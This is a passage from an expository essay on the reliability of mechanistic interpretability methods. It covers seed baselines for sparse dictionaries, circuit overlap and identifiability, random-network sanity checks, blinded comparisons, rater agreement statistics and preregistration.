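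The two Pythia SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Not all of the unshared features were noise. One feature in the first Pythia SAE was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs turned up counterparts only slowly, and about 35% of an SAE's features still had none in any of eight others.

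These percentages depend on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Older SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. A seed baseline therefore has to use the same architecture, size and sparsity as the comparison it supports.

The usual measure of overlap between circuits is the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in either circuit:

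$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits have the same number of nodes and share a fraction $s$ of them, their Jaccard overlap is $J=s/(2-s)$. At the sharing rates Paulo and Belrose found, $J$ would be 0.27 for Pythia and 0.18 for Llama. An overlap of 0.2 between circuits from two different methods might therefore be at least as high as the overlap between two runs of one method.

Circuits may be more stable than that, because they keep the features with the most influence. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that transcoder features aligned with single neurons usually recur. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the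 text.

But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features often reflect a low-dimensional *subspace*, a set of directions taken together, that does recur. Suppose a model uses a plane. One SAE covers it with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another covers it with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every feature is 60° from its nearest counterparts, so the highest cosine similarity is 0.5 and the two SAEs share no features by Paulo and Belrose's rule. They still represent the same plane, so comparing the subspaces would show that this is a difference in grain.

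### Different circuits with the same function

A baseline can show that a structural difference between two circuits is larger than noise, but not that the circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by running each circuit under conditions it had not been selected for. The circuits were made of the model's own attention heads and MLPs, and the task was to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

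Circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, and circuits for different bands contained different connections, which made them look specialised. But connections found for one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions from a single band also gave different circuits that performed similarly.

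These tests might have been unable to detect a real difference, so the team built a case with a known one. They trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations first confirmed that the two rules used different components. The team then applied their earlier procedure and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. A comparison of decompositions could use the same design, with repeated runs to show how small a difference can be and a known difference to check that the tests can detect one.

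The team warn that the tests can miss very small effects and cover only connections between whole components, not between features. Two circuits of transcoder features could therefore differ inside an MLP that this kind of analysis treats as a single component.

Mahale (2026) reports less reassuring results in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices in the search for a circuit, including how to ablate parts and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common summary placed the behaviour mainly in early layers (41% of circuits), and the next most common placed it in late layers (28%).

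Mahale argues that these aren't interchangeable versions of one circuit, because they succeed on different examples. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether they got an example right. *Cohen's kappa*, which compares observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, was close to zero:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}\approx0.015$$

This is good evidence that the circuits are unstable, but weaker evidence that there are many mechanisms. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections out of more than 32,000, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Circuits that can't do the task are poor evidence about how the model does it. At the most accurate sizes, accuracy reached 95% and agreement 92%. Kappa was still near zero because the few mistakes fell on different examples,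 which could happen even if the circuits contained the same mechanism with different noise.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale mainly varied the method. Even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the summary, 27% of pairs differed in whether early, middle or late layers dominated. Such differences are therefore common even with one model and one unit of analysis, before anyone changes the decomposition.

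The circuit Goodfire used as its standard is also uncertain. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found many different circuits for GPT-2's greater-than behaviour when they varied several settings at once. They recommend repeating the whole search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

### The prince and the princess

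The prince and princess graphs give a prompt baseline for a learned decomposition. With adversarial pruning, the princess graph has 150 subcomponents and the prince graph has 160, of which 95 appear in both at the same token position. The number of distinct nodes is 150 + 160 − 95 = 215, so

$$J=\frac{95}{215}\approx0.44$$

Braun and colleagues' decomposition has on average about 205 active subcomponents per position, or about 615 for the three tokens "The princess lost". Two random selections of 150 and 160 subcomponents from the same 615 would share about 39, for a Jaccard index of 0.14. This is only a rough estimate of the overlap expected by chance, because the two prompts don't activate exactly the same subcomponents.

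The overlap is well above that figure, but 55 nodes appear only in the princess graph and 65 only in the prince graph. The gender pathways account for some of these, but each pathway's core has just four subcomponents. Pruning the princess prompt again with new random masks would show how many of the other mismatches come from the pruning. If two princess graphs also overlapped by about 0.44, we shouldn't read those mismatches as differences between princes and princesses.

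The same calculation on the six-part graphs gives zero because they share no subcomponents. Yet each graph has one pathway from the noun through layer 3's attention and another that starts at "lost". For the second pathway, plain pruning kept two layer-2 subcomponents on the princess prompt and two layer-0 subcomponents on the prince prompt. Both layer-0 subcomponents also belong to the second pathway in the large princess graph. The two small circuits thus contain different parts of what appears to be the same pathway, a similarity that counting shared nodes would not detect.

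These counts are possible only because both graphs use the same decomposition and the two prompts line up token by token. A subcomponent has the same read and write vectors in the princess graph as in the prince graph, so a researcher can check whether it appears in both. Transcoder features and subcomponents are different objects, so the Jaccard index between a transcoder graph and a subcomponent graph would be zero even if both described the model perfectly, unless the researcher first decided which nodes to treat as equivalent.

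### Matching nodes from different decompositions

There are four common grounds for treating two unlike nodes as equivalent, and each has blind spots.

| Ground for matching | Two nodes match if | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | they are active on the same tokens | nodes that are active together but write different things |
| Output effect | they promote the same words | nodes that act through later nodes, or promote a word for different reasons |
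| Weight direction | their input and output vectors are similar | groups that cover the same subspace with different vectors |
| Intervention effect | ablating either changes the original model in the same way | nodes whose loss others make up for |

Activation correlation is the easiest measure to compute, but it depends on the text used and can understate a match between a broad node and a narrow one. When Shabalin and Piotrowski matched transcoder features to neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron. Even so, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly when the feature was active. The feature covers the neuron's stronger and more specific activations, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

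Matching parts by their effects on the output can merge parts that belong to different steps. In Anthropic's basketball example, matching parts by the words they promote could merge the sport and Jordan paths, which steering experiments showed to be largely independent.

Paulo and Belrose's method compares weight directions, which don't depend on a sample of text. It works well when both dictionaries read and write in the same places, but it is harder to apply across architectures. A CLT feature can have several decoders, so a researcher must choose which to compare with a PLT feature's single decoder. A subcomponent of a query matrix has no counterpart in either transcoder. The method also requires a cut-off, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the natural cut-off ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the transcoders they examined.

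Comparing intervention effects comes closest to testing what the model does, because the effects are changes in the original model. But the comparison can mislead when features are redundant. If seven Copenhagen features carry the same information, ablating any one may change nothing, so each would look different from the single CLT feature that replaces them. Ablating all seven together would be a fairer comparison.

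Shabalin and Piotrowski matched nodes by comparing their weights, activations, promoted words and positions in the circuit. Using all of these together is more convincing than using any single score, particularly when it matches groups of nodes and not just pairs. But matching is often unnecessary. For example, to test whether Gemma computes verb form separately, a researcher has to find and change verb form in Gemma itself, and doesn't need to decide which CLT feature corresponds to which PLT feature.

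### Whether there is one right circuit

Several circuits may still fit equally well after all these tests. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the available data could in principle determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list every circuit and try each one as a separate network.

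They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

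As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading.

These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations. They listed only 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation, so many of the 45,500 readings probably differ in location, not method. The test was also lenient, since the circuits only had to give the right output with the rest of the network removed. The six-part princess circuit passes nearly the same test but fails once other parts are restored.

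It is unclear how the problem scales to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a toy network on more tasks, up to four, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But the number rose with network size, and a language model both performs many tasks and is vastly larger than the toy networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops the argument by treating an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the original. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the error of an explanation $e$ as

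$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "what would the output be with this node at zero?", $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the answer from the original model, $S_e(q)$ is the answer from the explanation, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The distribution $\mu$ determines which questions count. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. Adding questions can rule out candidates that had zero error on the old ones, while removing questions can only increase the number of candidates with zero error.

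Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only A is perfect, and so is a circuit with only B. They are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't choose between them. Ablations in the full model give more information:

| Account | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A does the work | fails | works | fails |
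| Only B does the work | works | fails | fails |
| Either is enough | works | works | fails |
| The original model | works | works | fails |

The first two accounts are both wrong, although each came from a circuit with perfect output. The same discriminating test shows this here because a researcher can remove the parts separately.

Sometimes more than one account passes such tests, and there are several views on what to do then. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the model well enough for the task. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists already accept something similar, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

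In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to be falsifiable and to describe causes. They then give most weight to whether it is simple, fruitful and hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without spoiling it. These are sensible reasons to prefer one decent circuit over another, but the simplest circuit may not show the steps the model takes. In the XOR toy model, where the true circuit is known, simplicity would favour the CLT's lookup table, which is wrong.

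A realist, who thinks the model runs one particular algorithm, has the most reason to care about identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows this view but argues that the evidence must then single out that algorithm. When it doesn't, the paper recommends reporting every explanation the evidence still allows. For the princess prompt, a researcher could report that both circuits carry information from "princess" to "lost" through layer 3's attention, and leave open how many other parts the model needs.

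## Where subjective judgement enters and how it can be limited

Reporting every explanation that the evidence allows requires turning each graph into an explanation, which people still do mostly by eye. Two careful researchers with the same dictionary and the same prompt can find different circuits. A researcher who expects one method to do better also has many chances to favor it without noticing.

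### From the choice of prompt to the choice of what to publish

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a per-layer transcoder (PLT) for every layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text, and built attribution graphs. They then chose to have human experts derive the circuits, because they consider human-annotated circuits more accurate and easier to interpret than automated ones.

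The team's prompts include a picture of a sea otter, a sum drawn as an image, and a six-fingered hand that misleads the model. Striking prompts like these are good places to look for structure, but we can't use them to estimate how often a method finds it. When pruning, the team kept nodes up to a cumulative influence threshold of 0.8 and edges up to 0.98. This usually left fewer than 2,000 features, and the experts' circuit can contain only what remained after pruning.

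The experts then grouped features that seemed to have similar functions, judging each feature's function from the texts and images on which it was most active. Their general collection wasn't always enough, so for the otter graph they added 30 pictures of sea otters. This made the features much easier to interpret and the team more certain about them, but some of that certainty could come from the choice of pictures. With 30 otters in the collection, a feature for any wet, furry animal may have only otters among its top examples. Yang and colleagues found that late layers respond alike to otters, seals and beavers, so pictures of seals and beavers would have been a better test of an "otter" label.

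Writing the final account takes more judgement. For the sum 1 + 2, an expert has to decide whether a visual feature for "3" helps to compute the answer or only represents it, which the team says is hard to tell. For the six-fingered hand, the team suggests that the model has circuits that can count fingers, but that its general idea of a hand activates "five" more strongly. This may be right, but an account that includes both pathways could have explained a correct answer just as easily, unless the researcher predicts beforehand which pathway will determine the answer for a new picture.

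The team also tested its circuits by intervention. For a picture of Mars, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth, and the later features and the output changed to Earth. However, they ran these tests on the replacement model and inspected the changes in its predictions qualitatively. The tests can therefore confirm that the experts understood the replacement model, but not that Gemma works the same way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative evaluation is difficult because of the human effort involved.

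Labels can also be loose enough to fit almost anything. In its work on the greater-than circuit, Goodfire labelled one feature "greater-than" although it has no effect for some start years and promotes years around 12 and 4 as well as years above 39. The team suggested that the feature might combine several conditional rules, but a feature that combined unrelated behaviours would look much the same.

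Automatic scoring doesn't remove this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well single neurons and single transcoder features could detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers checked the text on which each chosen neuron or feature was most active, it contained the phrase for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons. Labelling the neurons from their scores would have mislabelled nearly all of them.

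Finally, researchers choose which results to publish. Goodfire, for example, described only the year features that it had picked by hand. Braun and colleagues edited the part of their model that predicts emoticons and presented the edit as a proof of concept. One planned edit that works is evidence that such edits are possible, but it doesn't show how often they work. Selection can also have a large effect on a comparison. If two equally good methods each win 10 of 20 comparisons, a researcher could publish eight wins and two losses for the preferred method without altering any result.

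### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues named one of these hazards in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A neuron in BERT, an early transformer, can seem to stand for a single simple concept when it responds to something more complicated. For example, a neuron might be most active on song titles in one collection of text and on the dates of battles in another. Someone who had only the first collection would call it a music neuron, and every example would support the label.

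A stricter check is to run the whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions with the standard analysis. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, one test in 20 gives a positive result by chance when there is no real effect, so 1,000 such tests produce about 50 false positives.

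The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT whose weights are all random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it correlates many directions in the network's activations with whether the review was positive, and some correlations pass the threshold. A standard correction for multiple tests removes these, but not effects that are large compared with guessing and no larger than those in a random network.

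To find such effects, the paper compares the trained network with $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score of an explanation on the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ its score on copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, then $\hat p=8/101\approx0.08$. Twenty random networks are enough to get $\hat p$ below 0.05, but only if the trained network outperforms all of them.

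The paper applies the test to *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. The first probes classified reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in negative reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained network's middle layers did better than those on random networks.

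Another experiment, which used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations, had a more favourable result. This time the random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers lowered that to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the difference was clear by the final layers. Keeping the embeddings made it possible to separate what the layers compute from the information the embeddings already contain.

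*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the equivalent finding for sparse dictionaries, which is a serious problem for anyone who chooses between decompositions by their interpretability ratings. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but the ratings measure whether a feature's examples have something in common, and a feature that responds to one word will pass even if the layers around it do nothing useful. One can also keep the trained model and randomise the dictionary, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines.

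Nobody seems to have made such tests a routine part of comparing circuits. They would take a lot of computation with transcoders, because a transcoder trained on the original model would fit a randomised one badly, so each random copy would need its own. A researcher could test the reader with less computation by shuffling the feature descriptions among the nodes of a finished graph and asking someone who doesn't know about the shuffling to explain the model's behaviour. If the explanation is as fluent and confident as the one for the real graph, the reader's general knowledge probably supplied most of it.

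### Nine blind case studies

To test their own reading of circuits, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from layer 8 of a GPT-2 Small transcoder and tried to work out what activated each one from the circuit alone, without seeing the text. They worried that someone who had already seen the examples would look for circuits that fit them. That person might ignore any spurious explanations the method also produced, and so overrate the method.

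The researchers could not read any prompt and referred to prompts and tokens only by number. They could use feature activations and circuits on those prompts, and anything they could calculate from the weights alone, such as which tokens would most activate an early feature.

For feature 355, the researchers started from token 37 of prompt 5701, where the feature was strongly active. The circuit led back to first-layer features at several positions. Those at token 37 would respond most strongly to variants of a semicolon, those at token 36 to years such as 1971, and those at token 31 to an opening bracket. At token 35, a feature in a later layer received its strongest connections from surname features. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside academic citations. A second prompt led to similar features, including one for words such as "Springer". They then looked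 at the text, which read "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This version of the test leaked information. First-layer features often respond to a single token, so knowing which were active can reveal much of the prompt. In seven of the nine cases, the researchers therefore also barred themselves from seeing which first-layer features were active. They counted five successes, two partial successes and two failures, of which these are examples:

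| Guess from the circuit | What the text showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| semicolons in academic citations | the same | success |
| mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | the same | success |
| past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | forms of "caught" only | mostly a success |
| biology as a subject of study | sciences in general, including economics | failure |
| phrases such as "with a total estimated" | a feature for local context | failure |

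In the last case, the researchers studied three of the six prompts on which the feature was most active and found signs of "estimated" in each. Many of the strongest examples did fit this guess, but weaker ones were quite different. Looking only at top examples had misled the researchers even though the words were hidden.

Deciding whether each guess succeeded also required judgement. The guess about "caught" was too broad and the guess about biology was too narrow, and it isn't obvious why only the second should count as a failure. The same people made the guesses and marked them. Even if we accept their marking, nine cases give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Five successes in nine are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 86%, and counting the partial successes gives a range of about 40% to 97%.

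Still, this is better evidence than nine explanations written after reading the examples, because each guess could have failed. Two did, and Dunefsky and colleagues reported them. The studies don't show that transcoders are better than other decompositions for this purpose, since no other method was tested on the same task.

### Blinding a comparison of two methods

The same paper also reports the blind rating of 50 transcoder and 50 SAE features mentioned in the first section. Dunefsky and colleagues chose a well-matched pair of dictionaries, with an L0 of 44 for the transcoder and 48 for the SAE, and almost the same prediction loss. The rater found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, but 6 of those transcoder features and 16 of those SAE features seemed to respond to a token whatever its context. Excluding them leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features with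 a recognisable pattern beyond a single token. The difference grows from 3 features to 13, but the larger figure depends on one person's judgement of which features to exclude.

A blind comparison of circuits would need more preparation. One person could build a graph with each method at settings fixed beforehand, redraw both in the same layout, and remove the methods' names. Readers would write an explanation from each graph and predict the result of an intervention. Someone who had seen neither the graphs nor the explanations would then run that intervention on the original model. Each method's score would be the accuracy of the predictions made from its graph. Asking readers which graph they prefer would be simpler, but it would reward neatness, so they would probably choose the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lookup table for the XOR network.

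Blinding would stop a reader from giving a favoured method the benefit of the doubt when labelling an awkward feature. It would not correct for the choices of whoever built the graphs. It could also fail because readers may recognise the method from the circuit. A chain of near-identical features suggests a PLT, long edges from the first layers suggest a CLT, and a node in a query matrix could only be a parameter subcomponent. Hiding the layer numbers would help, but readers may need them to interpret the circuit. The organisers could at least ask each reader afterwards to guess the method, and guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

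The number of cases matters as well. Suppose one method gives the better prediction in 8 of 10 blind comparisons. That sounds decisive, but a *sign test* asks how often two equally good methods would produce a result at least as uneven, in either direction:

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}=2\times\frac{45+10+1}{1024}\approx0.11$$

If two methods are equally good, one of them will still win at least 8 of 10 comparisons about one time in nine. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 9 wins. A method that wins 80% of the time has only about a 38% chance of winning that many. With 20 comparisons, 15 wins are enough, and the chance rises to about 80%.

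The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten sentences about wars with different start years would be closer to one case than to ten, since both methods would probably repeat whatever they did on the first. Most published comparisons of circuits cover a handful of behaviours, so by this standard they can show that a particular failure occurs but not which method is better in general.

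### Agreement between raters

If a single reader decides whether two circuits give the same explanation, nobody can tell how much the decision depends on that reader. Two raters could independently judge the same 40 pairs of circuits, for example, to measure how often they disagree.

| | Rater B: same | Rater B: different |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: same | 18 | 6 |
| Rater A: different | 4 | 12 |

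They agree on 30 pairs, so $p_o=0.75$. Some of this agreement would occur even if they ignored the circuits. Rater A answers "same" 60% of the time and rater B 55% of the time, so by chance alone they would agree on

$$p_e=0.60\times0.55+0.40\times0.45=0.51$$

of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, introduced in the previous section, is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.75-0.51}{1-0.51}\approx0.49$$

The raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This suggests that the circuits influenced their answers, but a different rater could easily give a different verdict on any single pair.

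Raw agreement can be very misleading when one answer is much more common. If both raters had said "same" on 30 pairs and disagreed on the other ten in the same way, agreement would again be 0.75. But chance agreement would be 0.78 and kappa about −0.14, meaning the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. A study should therefore publish the whole table, not just the percentage.

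Among the ten split pairs, rater A may call two circuits the same because they use the same algorithm, while rater B calls them different because one has seven nodes and the other has one. Written definitions would resolve that kind of disagreement. Dropping the split pairs would leave only the easy ones and make the method of judging look more reliable than it is.

Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that two raters are right. If they come from the same laboratory, they have probably learned to read graphs from the same examples and may make the same mistakes. I would trust a moderate kappa between a supporter of transcoders and a supporter of parameter decomposition more than a high one between two colleagues.

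### Fixing choices beforehand and inviting opponents

Random sampling is the simplest protection against choosing convenient prompts, though the sample is rarely completely random. To build attribution graphs from neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski used 30 short passages from the Pile, and kept only those whose next token was rare, had not appeared earlier in the passage, and was predicted correctly by the model. This filter avoids trivial predictions, as Anthropic's did for its 260 excerpts, but it also excludes the model's mistakes, which a good circuit should explain too. Random prompts may also seldom test the point in dispute. A random sample of web text might contain no memorised licence, for example, so two methods that differ on memorised text could look equivalent. A comparison therefore needs random prompts to estimate how often the methods disagree, and chosen prompts to find out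 why.

Researchers can also register their predictions in advance, as psychologists began to do after many of their published results failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this for interpretability. For the Copenhagen circuit, researchers would specify the intervention on Denmark, the layers, the strength, and how far Copenhagen's representation must fall to confirm the PLT account. This would stop them from trying several ranges of layers and reporting the one with the largest effect. They could still register an easy test, such as steering Gemma's last-layer verb feature, for which both accounts predict the same result.

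Giving the data to someone who expects a different result helps with that, because they have a reason to look for a hard test. Shabalin and Piotrowski did something similar when they returned to behaviours that others had explained with transcoders. Anthropic researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular positions in a line of text and help the model decide when to start a new line. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this kind, and seven of them followed the activation of a single neuron. At least in Gemma, then, much of what the dictionary seemed to reveal was already available in the model's own neurons.

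Critics who reanalyse a result also have preferences. Shabalin and Piotrowski were looking for neurons that match features, and they counted only features with a clean peak, which may be the ones most likely to match a neuron. One of the seven features matched a neuron in its activation but not in its weights, so it didn't meet their own definition of a neuron-aligned feature. A reanalysis is most useful when both sides agree beforehand on what would change their minds.

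### Tests with a right answer

Some evaluations replace opinions about a feature with a task that has a correct answer. In *intruder detection*, a judge sees several texts on which a feature is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. With four real examples and one intruder, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. In a *sort evaluation*, the judge sees examples from different features and has to match another example to its feature. Neither test requires the judge to describe the feature, so a clever label can't improve a bad feature's score.

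Whoever selects the examples still has considerable influence. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sort evaluations on neurons and transcoder features from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons scored about as well as features when the examples came from the top of each part's activation range, but their scores fell noticeably compared with the features' when the examples were sampled across the whole range. A supporter of either method could therefore choose the sampling rule that favours it. The fairest rule for a circuit is probably to sample near the part's activation on the prompt under study, since the circuit has to explain that activation.

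The result also depends on the choice of intruder. Texts about Copenhagen are much easier to tell apart from a text about cooking than from one about Oslo. If a test uses only random intruders, a feature for Copenhagen and a feature for any Scandinavian city may get the same score, although they would lead to different accounts of a circuit. Both kinds of test also examine one feature at a time, so a feature can get a perfect score even if its connections are wrong or unimportant.

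Language models now do much of the judging. They can score thousands of features overnight using the same instructions for each, and a researcher can keep the name of the method out of the prompt. But two runs of one model will agree even where both are wrong, so high agreement between them is weaker evidence of correctness than high agreement between independent people. A model that both writes and scores the labels may also score them too highly because they match its own output patterns.

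A judge can even build the conclusion into the circuit by choosing which neurons to include. To study how Gemma 3 27B represents distress, Shabalin and Piotrowski started from a steering vector for distress, collected neurons that it affected, and had Claude Haiku keep the ones that seemed to relate to apology or distress. This is a sensible way to find such neurons, but the resulting list can't show that the circuit is mainly about distress, because the filter removed any neurons that would suggest otherwise. Testing that would require knowing how many neurons Haiku rejected and how much they affected the output. They acknowledge that they ran no systematic human evaluation, and that their automatic scores may favour neurons that are merely correlated with the concept being tested.

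### What expert reading can find

Experts still need to read the graphs. A metric can only detect the kinds of failure its designers anticipated, and people found several of the failures in the earlier sections by looking at a graph and noticing something odd. No score flagged the missing exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark, and the CLT's graph for the software licence seemed reasonable until Lange and colleagues compared it with another.

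Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, but encouraged researchers to start from it if they turned it into clear, falsifiable hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. Requiring researchers to register a prediction before looking at a graph would probably prevent more discoveries than errors. Exploration becomes a problem when a researcher presents the same reading, on the same prompts, as both the discovery and the test.

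The "caught" feature in the blind case studies is a good example of how to separate them. After learning what the feature responded to, Dunefsky and colleagues noticed that "caught" was a participle in all the top examples, as in "He was caught", so they compared that sentence with "He caught the ball". In the original model, the feature's activations on the two sentences were 19.97 and 0.81, a ratio of about 25 to 1. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The transcoders had largely lost a distinction that the original model makes, and this loss would hardly have changed an average over web text.

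Two sentences are too few to count as a measurement, but someone could now write a hundred such pairs with other verbs, choose the features to measure before seeing any activations, and compute the same ratios with PLTs and with CLTs. The person who wrote the sentences wouldn't need to know which dictionary produced which numbers.
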